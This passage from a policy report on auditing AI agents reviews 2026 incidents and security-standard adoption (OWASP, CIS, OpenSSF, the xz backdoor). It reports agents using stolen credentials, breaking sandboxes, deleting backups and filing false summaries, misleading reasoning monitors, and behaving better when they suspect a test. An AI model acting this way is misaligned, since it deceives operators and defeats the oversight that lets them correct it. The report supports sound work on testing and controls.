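By that measure, agents in two of the four cases acted harmfully or deceptively through permitted actions. The AISI agent opened accounts, submitted code and sent messages, and Haiku filled in public forms. Anthropic's evaluations partly fit this description, because anyone may publish a Python package, but the model then used stolen credentials. Most of the damage at Hugging Face came from clearly unauthorised access, but the agents built their first message board with credentials that OpenAI had issued to them.

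A permission system can allow or forbid sending messages, but it can't allow only honest ones. AISI can respond by removing the ability to post, because a hacking exercise doesn't need it. A company that uses an agent to answer its customers can't do that, so it would have to have a person or another system check the agent's messages before customers see them. That reviewer would need some source of information other than the agent.

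These incidents show a weakness in relying on an agent's stated reasoning. Anthropic checked its evaluation transcripts with a set of monitors that read models' reasoning. They caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's argument that it was in a simulation also misled the monitoring. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A reviewer who compares the agent's message with its actions is less likely to be misled this way.

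### How representative the cases are

Four cases are too few to establish a rate, and the two sets of figures available differ widely. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 acted outside the test in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. The set-ups explain much of the difference. AISI had deliberately left the internet open, and in several runs a faulty prompt made it seem to the agent that no legitimate solution existed. Neither figure shows how often an agent in an ordinary business would misbehave. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for the break-ins, but it is less reassuring about unwanted actions in general, because nobody had given the model such an instruction in the visa case.

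The evidence also comes mostly from the organisations responsible. They chose what to release, though OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all arranged or planned reviews by METR, an independent evaluator. Their disclosures are probably incomplete. In September, Transluce, an outside research lab, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). Transluce also found activity on other government sites that it couldn't clearly trace to OpenAI.

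A less obvious bias is that incidents are more likely to come to light when they affect outsiders. An agent that breaks into another company leaves traces on machines its operator doesn't control, and the victim may complain. If an agent misleads its own operator while using valid credentials, there are no such traces and no outside victim. The known incidents are therefore mostly ones in which an agent reached outsiders, which isolation is good at preventing, so they probably make isolation look more sufficient than it is.

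### The hidden deletion

The version of the case in which the missing backups were concealed is an example of a less visible incident. The agent was working in its own company's cloud account, where it was supposed to be, so cutting it off from the internet would have made no difference.

Permissions would have saved the files if the company had named the few folders the agent could clear and blocked deletion everywhere else. A list of forbidden actions can leave some out. Anthropic's rules for Haiku named particular things the agent must not do, and the agent found something they didn't cover. A company that forbids deleting the main database may forget to protect the backups.

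The agent may still be unable to meet its savings target. OpenAI and AISI both link their agents' worst behaviour to tasks that were impossible or looked impossible. In Anthropic's evaluations, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task. So the company should also let the agent stop and report that it cannot reach the target, without treating that report as a failure. This would cost the company almost nothing, and an auditor could check that the option exists.

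The false summary is harder to deal with because writing the summary is part of the agent's job, so that permission can't be taken away. The Hugging Face case suggests that a log outside the agent's control can survive deliberate tampering, but the log also has to be checked promptly. Anthropic had transcripts of its April incident for about three months before anyone found the problem in them, and the company with the missing backups had only three weeks before its disk failed. Automatically comparing the summary with the cloud provider's record of deletions each morning might have revealed the false summary while the files were still recoverable.

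The comparison should use the record of actions and give little weight to the agent's notes. In this version the notes happen to be incriminating, because the agent wrote that the operator would object. An agent that reasoned as Mythos 5 did might have written that the backup policy was obviously out of date, and a monitor reading the notes might have agreed. Even if the company had saved the backups by blocking the deletion, the agent could still have falsely reported that it had "compressed old archives" when it had done nothing.

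## Whether a requirement against deception can be written and tested

To deal with false reports as well as lost files, a consortium would have to write a requirement that two auditors working separately would apply the same way.

### What an auditor needs

An auditor needs to know exactly what to test and which results count as a pass. The auditor also needs a procedure that gives the same result when someone else repeats it, and enough access to carry it out.

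A rule on permissions can meet all of these conditions. Suppose a standard requires that an agent's account be unable to delete anything in the backup folder without a named person's approval. The auditor uses the agent's credentials to try to delete a dummy file there without approval, through each tool the agent has, and fails the company if any attempt works. One attempt per tool is enough, because a permission check gives the same result every time unless someone changes the settings.

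Compare that with an instruction to "detect deceptive behaviour by agents":

| What the auditor needs | Permission rule | "Detect deceptive behaviour" |
|---|---|---|
| A defined object | One account and one folder | Unclear which statements count, or to whom |
| A threshold | No successful deletions | None |
| A repeatable procedure | Try to delete a dummy file with each tool | None, so each auditor would invent one |
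| Access | The company's own systems | Possibly the model's reasoning or training records, which the company may not have |

One auditor might pass a company because it had bought a monitoring product, while another might fail it because nobody could say how many lies the product missed. The second auditor would have a point, since UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with efficacy and limits that are "poorly understood". OWASP's advice to check whether agents behave consistently has the same problem.

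### Counting false reports

"Deception" is a vague term, so researchers count something narrower. In cases where a model continued sabotage that it had reasoned about earlier in the record, UK AISI compared what the model told users with what it wrote in its private reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview presented the work as benign in 65% of these cases, compared with 5–8% for two other Claude models. AISI doesn't know what caused the difference. The measure is good, but it requires access to the model's reasoning.

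Comparing an agent's report with its actions requires less access. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice, a researcher who tests models for cheating, describes coding tasks in which Claude Fable 5.2 claimed to have used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did. Automated graders flagged these runs, but the model's account was so plausible that peralice at first thought the graders were wrong.

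*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in simulated versions of services such as Slack and PayPal. A program checks the final state of the service, for example whether a payment went through, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's own account. In these tests, agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits often carried out a harmful action and then replied with a refusal, so a reviewer who read only the refusal would have passed them.

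A consortium could build a requirement on the same principle. A rough draft might read:

> The agent completes a set of ordinary office tasks, using the harness and permissions that its supplier ships. In some tasks, it cannot reach its target without breaking a stated rule. After each task, it lists every deletion and payment it made and every message it sent. The test must show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these lists contradict the system's log.

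The unreachable targets are there because similar tasks preceded some of the worst behaviour in the 2026 incidents.

This draft never mentions deception, and an agent would fail it for an honest miscount as well as for a lie. To tell the two apart, an auditor would have to establish whether the false statement helped the agent do what it was doing, which is often impossible. Failing both is harsh on agents that make honest mistakes, but both misinform a customer who relies on the list. A consortium could soften the rule by failing only lists that leave out a forbidden action.

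The draft also misses a lot of deception. An agent could list every deletion correctly but mislead its operator about why it made them, or send customers false messages. An agent may also be more honest when asked for a complete list than when left to write its own summary.

### How many trials it would take

Let *p* be the chance that the agent gives a false list in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record that long would happen only 5% of the time:

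(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the supplier therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a false list. Even at that rate, a company whose agent does 200 tasks a day could still get a false list every five days.

Exposing an agent that misbehaves often takes far fewer trials. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of AISI's 43 runs, and at that rate 13 runs give about a 95% chance of seeing misbehavior at least once.

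A rule that allows no failures will also reject some good agents. An agent that gives false lists at a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would have about a 26% chance of giving at least one in 3,000 trials. If the consortium allowed one failure, the supplier would need about 4,750 trials to support the same bound, and this agent's chance of rejection would drop to about 8%.

Suppliers could exploit the test by repeating it until their agent passes. An agent that gives false lists at a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the test once, but a 40% chance of passing at least once if the supplier runs the whole test ten times. The standard would have to require suppliers to report every attempt.

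The calculation depends on the trials being independent. An auditor who runs the same ten tasks 300 times each learns mostly about those ten tasks. The runs also have to be isolated from one another. In AISI's exercise they were not, and later agents used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. Chen and colleagues keep runs separate by resetting each simulated service to a fixed state.

Their work suggests that a test with 6,682 tasks is feasible, though building it took 17 specialists 20 months. But all the attack tasks involve a malicious user or outsider, and the harmless tasks only measure whether the agent is useful. A consortium could reuse the testing infrastructure, but someone would have to write tasks in which nobody attacks the agent and a false report would make the agent's work look better.

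Grading errors weaken the result further. UK AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. If a grader missed one false list in five, 3,000 apparently clean trials would support an upper bound of only 1 in 800 on the rate of false lists.

### When the agent suspects a test

The calculation so far assumes that the agent behaves in the test as it does at work. This is doubtful because models can recognise or suspect that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's tests of models before their release. In 96% of runs in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report on the findings, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

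Suppose, pessimistically, that a trial reveals nothing if the agent considered that it might be a test. Only 4% of the 3,000 trials would then be informative:

3,000 × 0.04 = 120 trials

3 ÷ 120 = 0.025, or 2.5%

The upper bound rises from 0.1% to 2.5%, and the supplier would need 75,000 trials to bring it back down.

This is a worst case because a model can consider whether it is being tested without changing its behavior. The 96% also comes from an alignment test, and a model may be less suspicious when asked to tidy a long list of storage folders.

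Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect a test, at least the newest ones. peralice gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, then added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result also matters for Mythos 5.2, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. If false lists also became five times rarer in tests, a measured rate just under 0.1% would correspond to nearly 0.5% in real work. But peralice calls the findings "very tentative", and nobody has shown that the same ratio applies to other kinds of misbehaviour.

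In Anthropic's own measure, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews transcripts of simulated situations, and a judge scores whether awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

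Models may behave better when they suspect a test, but they may also take more risks if they conclude that nothing is real, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A standard should count every failure, including those where the agent wrote that nothing was real, because otherwise a supplier could explain away nearly any bad result.

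A clean record deserves more caution, and the 2.5% upper bound may be too low. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness of tests into words, so it may have suspected a test in some of the 120 trials where it appeared not to. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) describes a more extreme possibility, in which a covertly misaligned model acts as if it were under evaluation unless it is certain that it is in real use. Such a model would pass all 3,000 trials, and running more wouldn't expose it.

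Evaluators can try to make their tests harder to recognise. UK AISI built a tool that imitates realistic deployments, on top of an open-source testing program called Petri. But realism carries risks, as open internet access did in AISI's July exercise. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring.

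Open-source consortia face an extra difficulty because they normally publish everything, including tests that models may then see. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where a model recognised a public benchmark and obtained the answers. Answers to such tests also leak onto the web through papers and blog posts. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, argues that developers should filter details of specific evaluations out of training data. A consortium can't count on every developer doing that, but it could publish the method and scoring rules and let assessors keep the tasks private and replace them regularly, as examination boards do. Outsiders would then find it harder to check whether the tasks were fair.

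### Anthropic's sandbox results

Anthropic's sandbox tests show what standards writers can learn from measuring how often models break sandbox limits. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%.

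The test measured whether a model stayed within a boundary, not whether it lied about crossing it, so an agent could score well and still give false lists. The figures also do not predict how often customers would see this behaviour, because Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox. A properly configured sandbox should stop most of these attempts.

The results show that a test can distinguish between models. The gap between 39% and about 3% is too large to be due to chance in any reasonably sized test, and a company choosing between Mythos 5 and its successor could use it. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to help a buyer, since reliably telling two models with those rates apart would take more than 100,000 scenarios for each.

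The reason the rate fell is less clear. Better training may explain it, but Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A similar question arose after the July incident. AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether training or awareness of the evaluation was responsible. Opus 5.5's results slightly favour training, since it did about as well as Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox but scored somewhat lower for test awareness.

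These figures also make it awkward to choose a limit. If a consortium applied the 1 in 1,000 limit to this test, all three models would fail, the best by a factor of about 30. A 5% limit would pass the two newer models and fail Mythos 5, but its main justification would be that it fits the existing results. The limit should depend on how much harm a crossing could do in a given job, and the consortium should set it before anyone runs the test. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) similarly complains that scores rose on Anthropic's tests for biological risk, but Anthropic did not make clear what score would have triggered the next threshold.

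### Who could run the test

A company that deploys an agent could run the draft test itself, using the agent, a copy of its systems filled with dummy data, and the logs. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $40 per million output tokens. A trial that used 200,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens would cost $2, so 3,000 trials would cost about $6,000. Running the pessimistic estimate of 75,000 trials would cost $150,000, too much for most small businesses.

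The company would then have to decide how long the result stays valid. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, the one for Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September, and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. That makes three models in ten weeks. A new model can differ greatly from an older one, as the drop from 39% to about 3% in the sandbox shows, and the next change could be an increase. A certificate should therefore name the model version, safeguards, harness and permissions, and lapse when any of them changes materially.

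Deployers are at a disadvantage mainly because they see only what the agent does. They usually have no access to the model's weights, training records or full internal reasoning, so they can't tell whether an agent gave 3,000 accurate lists because it reports honestly or because it recognised the test. Anthropic needed tools that read the model's internal activity to get its 43% figure. Developers also have far more evidence of past behaviour. After finding a fourth break-in by one of its models, Anthropic scanned about 481 million of its own transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

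Outside assessors get an intermediate level of access. METR (2026) had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, could see its reasoning, and received answers and benchmark scores from Anthropic. But METR was assessing the model's ability to do AI research, and its later evaluation of Mythos 5.2 had the same focus. A government institute can specialise more. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models, acting as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, would sabotage safety research and whether they could distinguish evaluations from real use. A consortium's volunteers could repeat parts of such a study through an ordinary customer account, but they could examine a model before its release only if the developer let them.

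### Alternatives to a pass mark

A standard could require suppliers to test and disclose without setting a pass mark. The supplier would run the false-list test by a published method, then report the model version, the number of trials and every failure. It would have to repeat some trials with a line announcing the test, as peralice did, and publish the difference in results. An auditor could check that the supplier had done all this and left nothing out. The comparison would be less useful for a model that already treats nearly every run as a possible test, because the extra line adds little information. A supplier with terrible results could still meet the requirement, so it would help only if customers read the results and could switch suppliers.

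Another option is a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is close to one. Its misalignment section rests on eight numbered claims, one of which is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. A safety case can draw on evidence that no single test captures, and the developer can revise it. Anthropic, for example, raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after the cybersecurity incidents.

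That revision also shows that a careful argument can be overconfident. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a safety case exists, but judging whether it is right takes specialists with access to the evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". A deployer could write a more modest case, arguing that its agent can't do serious damage even if it lies. That argument would rest on the deployer's permissions and backups, which an ordinary auditor can inspect.

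Limits on what an agent may do are the easiest requirements to write and test. It matters much less here whether the agent can tell it is being tested, because the auditor checks that the storage system blocks forbidden requests, whether or not the agent would make them. The limits can also change as a company learns more about its agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should depend less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. A standard could apply this by letting an agent delete files in one folder for a month, then requiring a named manager to review the log before extending its access.

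Limits alone don't detect the false summary, but a consortium could also require companies to automatically compare the agent's report with an independent log each day and raise an alert when they disagree. To test this, an auditor would write false reports, mix them in with real ones and count the alerts. If the auditor planted 59 false reports and the company caught them all, the auditor could be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of false reports like those. The calculation is the same as before, but it requires far fewer trials because the threshold is lower. No model has to misbehave during the audit, so it doesn't matter whether the agent suspects a test. The staff might be more alert if they expected an audit, so the auditor should plant the reports without warning.

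This check covers only statements that someone can compare with a log, so it would not detect an invented witness in a message to the police. The falsehoods an agent actually tells may also be subtler than the ones the auditor makes up.

A consortium could write the access limits and the planted-report check now, because the companies that follow its guidance own everything the auditor needs. It could also publish the false-list test as a disclosure format, with trial counts and reporting rules fixed in advance. It could provide a template for safety cases too, but it would need developers' evidence and outside specialists to judge safety cases about models. It should not yet certify that an agent gives false reports less than once in 1,000 tasks. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems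 are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. To defend such a certificate, a consortium would need measurements of how much agents change their behaviour when they suspect they are being tested, repeated for each new model.

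## How far consortium standards were adopted and what they achieved

A consortium could require access limits and a check for false reports now, but the requirement would have no effect until companies followed it, and perhaps little even then. OWASP, CIS and OpenSSF have all published security work, some of it more than twenty years old. There is good evidence that people used this work, but much weaker evidence that it made anyone safer.

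### How an awareness list reached the card industry

OWASP published its first Top 10 in 2003, and NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) counts the 2025 edition as the eighth. By the 2013 edition, OWASP could name several organisations and rulebooks that referred to the list, including the US Federal Trade Commission and PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard.

PCI DSS probably mattered most. Shops and payment firms must follow it to handle cards, so it reached companies that would never have sought advice from volunteers. Stealthbits, a security vendor, attributes the list's rise partly to those references.

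The list was also easy to reuse. Someone drafting a contract could cite ten named risks in one line, and toolmakers could sort their tools' findings under the same headings. OWASP's volunteers updated it for free. Stealthbits quotes Dave Wichers, then an OWASP board member, as saying in 2013 that a new edition every three years balanced the work involved against how much the risks had changed. That pace may suit web applications, but developers release new AI models far more often.

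The OWASP Top 10 can't show whether web applications became safer. It always has ten entries, so if every flaw on it became half as common, the ranking would look the same. OWASP has also renamed and merged categories, and the companies that supply its data change from one edition to the next. Injection and broken access control appear in both the first edition and the latest, so these problems have lasted, but they could be much rarer now.

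Vulnerability counts don't help much in measuring the list's effect either. *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) cites an industry figure that recorded CVEs grew by 463% in ten years, but over the same period people wrote far more software and searched it harder for flaws. To measure the list's effect, someone would have had to test similar applications in the same way every few years and compare developers who used the list with developers who didn't. No one seems to have done this. OWASP's list has been very widely adopted, but there is almost no evidence about whether it has reduced harm.

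The Top 10 for agents could be written into contracts in the same way. A customer might require a supplier to address all ten risks, including rogue agents. But because OWASP and its readers define that entry inconsistently, the supplier could interpret it as being about compromised agents, describe its defences against attackers, and truthfully say that it had met the contract's terms.

### How the CIS Controls became a measure of legal care

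Data protection laws often require reasonable security without defining it. California's law asks for "reasonable security procedures and practices", according to Hogan Lovells' *Reasonable Security Becomes Reasonably Clear to the California Attorney General*. In a February 2016 report on data breaches, the state's attorney general, Kamala Harris, took the view that a company lacks reasonable security unless it implements every CIS Control that applies to it, according to Hunton's *California Attorney General Releases Report Defining "Reasonable" Data Security* (2016). There were 20 controls at the time.

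Hogan Lovells called this an effort to "regulate-by-report". Cooley (2016), another law firm, observed that the attorney general had framed a recommendation as a directive. A commentary on JD Supra, a legal site, objected that Harris had turned an "aspirational ceiling" into a minimum requirement. It argued that many organisations would find the 20 controls, which contained more than 100 sub-controls, impossible to implement. Courts don't have to follow an attorney general's report, but the attorney general's office can sue companies, so company lawyers had good reason to read the report closely.

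California used the CIS Controls as a minimum. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company sued over a data breach blamed on poor security can defend itself by showing that its written security programme reasonably conforms to one of several recognised frameworks, including the CIS Controls. Utah and Connecticut passed related laws in 2021, though Connecticut's protects companies only from punitive damages.

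If the list leaves something out, a customer can still argue under California's view that reasonable care required more than the minimum. A company that has followed the list has much less to fear from that argument under a law like Ohio's.

Suppose a company's agent misjudges a request and sends customers' personal records to the wrong firm, then reports that it sent a routine invoice. The company finds out a month later, and the customers sue, arguing that it should have compared the agent's reports with an independent log. The company replies that it followed the CIS Controls, which don't require that comparison. If a court accepts that its security programme conformed, the customers could lose because of an omission in the Controls, whereas the same omission in an awareness list would only have meant that nobody was warned.

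Ohio's defence would not cover the missing backups, because nobody acquired any data. The company would have to settle its losses with its insurer, cloud provider or customers under whatever contracts it had signed. These laws address breaches of personal data, but an agent can also do damage in other ways.

Legal recognition doesn't show how many companies follow the controls, or whether those that do suffer fewer breaches. CIS's main evidence for effectiveness is its Community Defense Model. CIS lists the techniques used in common types of attack, according to MITRE's public catalogue, and works out which of its safeguards counter each one. In the 2021 version, it found that the most basic group of safeguards countered roughly three quarters of the techniques.

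This is a sensible way to decide what to recommend first, but it assumes that companies implement each safeguard properly and that the safeguard works. CIS also did the mapping itself. Few independent studies compare breaches at companies with and without the controls, and such studies would be hard to do well because companies that follow demanding frameworks usually also have more money and larger security teams. The model also starts from attackers' techniques, so even full coverage of those techniques would not show whether the controls work against an agent that goes wrong by itself.

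### What OpenSSF's tools reached

OpenSSF grew out of the response to Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that was disclosed in 2014 and affected millions of servers. Much of the internet relied on OpenSSL, but only a handful of poorly funded people maintained it. The Linux Foundation created the Core Infrastructure Initiative to support such projects, and OpenSSF, founded in 2020, took over its work. In May 2022 the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF published a mobilisation plan that would cost about $150 million over two years. Companies pledged about $30 million of that at the launch.

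Some of OpenSSF's tools are free, and these spread faster. Scorecard, launched in November 2020, automatically examines a project's code repository. *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022) describes 18 checks, each scored from 0 to 10, and a total that weights serious risks more heavily. One check looks for signs that someone reviews code before it is merged.

When Zahan and Williams collected Scorecard results, OpenSSF's public dataset had scores for 761,602 repositories. This is the number of projects OpenSSF scanned, and it doesn't measure adoption because a project can have a score even if its maintainer has never heard of Scorecard.

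The results are better evidence of what projects do. Zahan and Williams analysed 146,951 repositories behind packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. About three quarters scored zero for code review, and about 86% scored zero for branch protection, a setting that blocks changes to the main copy of the code unless they pass certain checks.

Sigstore and SLSA help users find out where a package came from. Sigstore is a free service for signing software without a long-lived secret key that someone could steal. npm adopted it in 2023 and PyPI, the Python registry, in 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). A package can now carry a signed record, called an attestation, of the automated process that built it. npm's attestations follow SLSA's format.

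Two studies from 2026 sampled and counted packages differently, and reached very different estimates of how common these records are. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) checked the latest release of packages in four registries and found attestations on only 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found them for about 40% of packages on npm and PyPI. It counted a package if any of its releases had an attestation, and gave extra weight to frequent publishers. It also included only packages with at least four releases since April 2024, which excludes the many packages that nobody has touched for years.

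| Practice | Where | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation on the latest release | All packages in four registries (Solarin and colleagues) | 2.0–6.6% |
| Attestation on any release | Regularly updated packages on npm and PyPI (Santos-Grueiro) | 43% and 40% |
| Any score above zero for code review | npm repositories (Zahan and Williams) | 24% |
| Any score above zero for branch protection | npm repositories (Zahan and Williams) | 14% |

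Many active projects have adopted signing within three years, probably in large part because the registries have built-in support for it. SLSA's more demanding parts have done worse. Tamanna, Fahl and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework*, collected 1,523 discussions of SLSA from 233 code repositories and read 179 of them closely. The most common difficulties were with implementation. People struggled to generate build records for unusual set-ups and to keep the tooling working as it changed. One developer had got the official tool to run by making "an educated guess from the instructions", but still couldn't tell which file path to give it.

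Other people found SLSA's terms unclear or doubted that it was relevant to their project. Tamanna and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of respondents found some SLSA practices difficult, such as building software in complete isolation from outside resources. People who write about SLSA on GitHub have at least considered using it, so their discussions provide little evidence about the much larger number of projects that have not.

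### Whether the practices made software safer

In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) found that packages with higher Scorecard scores had more reported vulnerabilities. The scores explained only 9% to 12% of the variation, and the correlation may arise because popular, well-run projects attract more people who look for flaws and report them.

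Zahan and Williams tried again with much more data. They counted vulnerabilities in each project's dependencies as well as its own code, and adjusted for factors such as age, size and downloads. They also matched projects that scored above the median with otherwise similar projects below it. The higher-scoring projects had about 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities. The average number of open vulnerabilities was 16.4 and the median was 1.

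Higher-scoring projects took longer to replace vulnerable components, though. In the smaller set of 22,543 projects with usable data, they took about 75 days longer, and the average was nearly three years. Higher scores were associated with faster replacement in larger and newer projects but slower replacement in smaller and older ones, perhaps because the extra procedures burdened their few maintainers. Code review, analyzed separately, was associated with more known vulnerabilities. Zahan and Williams suggest that reviewers find flaws that would otherwise go unnoticed.

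This is better evidence than OWASP or CIS can offer, but it doesn't establish that adopting the practices caused the improvement. The data come from a single point in time. A conscientious maintainer may both turn on branch protection and write careful code, and matching on size and downloads doesn't control for that. Solarin and colleagues had the same problem with attestations when they tried to rebuild packages from source to check that the published versions matched. Packages with attestations did better, but more because of how their developers worked in general than because of the information in the attestation.

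A consortium that asks companies to compare agents' reports with logs will face the same problem, because the first to volunteer will probably be those that already supervise their agents well.

Santos-Grueiro tested a security measure against actual attacks, which is closer to measuring harm. Since November 2025 pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, has offered a setting that blocks a new release if it has weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. The setting is meant to catch attackers who steal a maintainer's password and publish directly, without the usual attestation. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 such attacks, involving 41 malicious releases. The setting would have flagged 17 of those releases, but the attackers had enough access to add the missing evidence and get 15 of the 17 past the check.

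The setting also can't help a package that never had attestations. Only 17.5% of the npm packages that attackers compromised between April 2023 and September 2026 had earlier evidence for comparison. The setting blocks some legitimate updates too, including a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

A much cruder rule, refusing to install anything less than a day old, did better. It would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, because people usually spotted them and the registry removed them within hours. The rule doesn't depend on recognising an attacker. A company could similarly hold an agent's deletions for a few days before making them permanent, though this would save the files only if someone noticed the pending deletions in time.

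### The xz backdoor

The closest human precedent for a deceptive agent is a contributor to XZ Utils who used the name Jia Tan. XZ Utils is a compression tool that nearly every Linux system includes, and its maintainer, Lasse Collin, ran it as an unpaid hobby.

*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reconstructs what happened from the project's code history, mailing list and GitHub activity. Tan proposed a first small patch in October 2021 and was soon reviewing other people's code competently. In the spring of 2022, accounts with no previous history on the mailing list, probably false identities, began to complain that Collin was too slow and needed help. According to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), Collin replied that Tan "will have a bigger role in the future".

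By December 2022 Tan had set up the project's new home on GitHub and published a release. Over the next year Tan took over most of the maintenance. Much of this work was documentation and translation, which showed steady activity but drew little scrutiny. The first malicious change came in January 2024, more than two years after Tan's first patch. Przymus and Durieux count only eight malicious changes among hundreds of ordinary ones.

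Tan hid the main part of the backdoor in two files that looked like samples for testing the compression software. A script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public source code. The backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key into many Linux servers through SSH, the standard tool for logging in remotely.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the XZ Utils backdoor largely by luck. He noticed that logins on a test system were using too much processing power. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, measured a failed login at about 0.8 seconds with the new version of the library and 0.3 seconds without it. He traced the slow logins, along with odd warnings from an error-checking tool, to XZ Utils. He published the finding on 29 March 2024, before most Linux distributions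 had put the new version into their stable releases. The security writer Schneier, in *XZ Utils Backdoor*, concluded that "we got really, really lucky" and doubted that it was the only attempt of its kind.

When the backdoor caused errors, Tan also tried to explain the warnings away by publishing a new version that supposedly fixed them and discussing the "fixes" on public mailing lists. Besides hiding the change, Tan was trying to keep deceiving people who had begun to notice something. The agent in AISI's July exercise did something similar when it edited its earlier posts after someone challenged its code.

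### What the existing checks missed

Tan was by then an insider with legitimate access, so identity checks would have found nothing wrong. A signature would have correctly shown that an authorised maintainer had made the release. A SLSA build record might have helped more, because building from the public source on a hosted service would have left out the hidden script or forced Tan to put it in public view. But the test files were already in the public source, and few reviewers would have been suspicious of unreadable binary files in a compression tool's test folder.

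*What can we learn about the backdooring of xz* (jvt.me, 2024) points out that Tan could push changes through alone, and suggests using Scorecard's code-review check to find other projects with that weakness. The check would flag too many projects, since about three quarters of npm repositories score zero on it. According to Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), it also didn't apply to single-maintainer projects, which are the ones most like XZ Utils before Tan arrived.

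The first version of SLSA, in 2021, also included requirements for source code, such as review by two trusted people. Version 1.0, in April 2023, kept only the build requirements and postponed the rest, less than a year before the backdoor. Tamanna and colleagues found that practitioners doubted whether two-party review was feasible, which is understandable because many projects don't have a second person.

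*Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the frameworks would have helped. It used 106 reports on xz and two other major incidents to list the attackers' techniques, then matched these to the security tasks in ten frameworks. Of the 29 tasks that counter something the xz attackers did, Scorecard includes 14%, SLSA 7% (two tasks), and OWASP's standard for verifying software components 17%. A long government guide from NIST includes 69%, the most of the ten.

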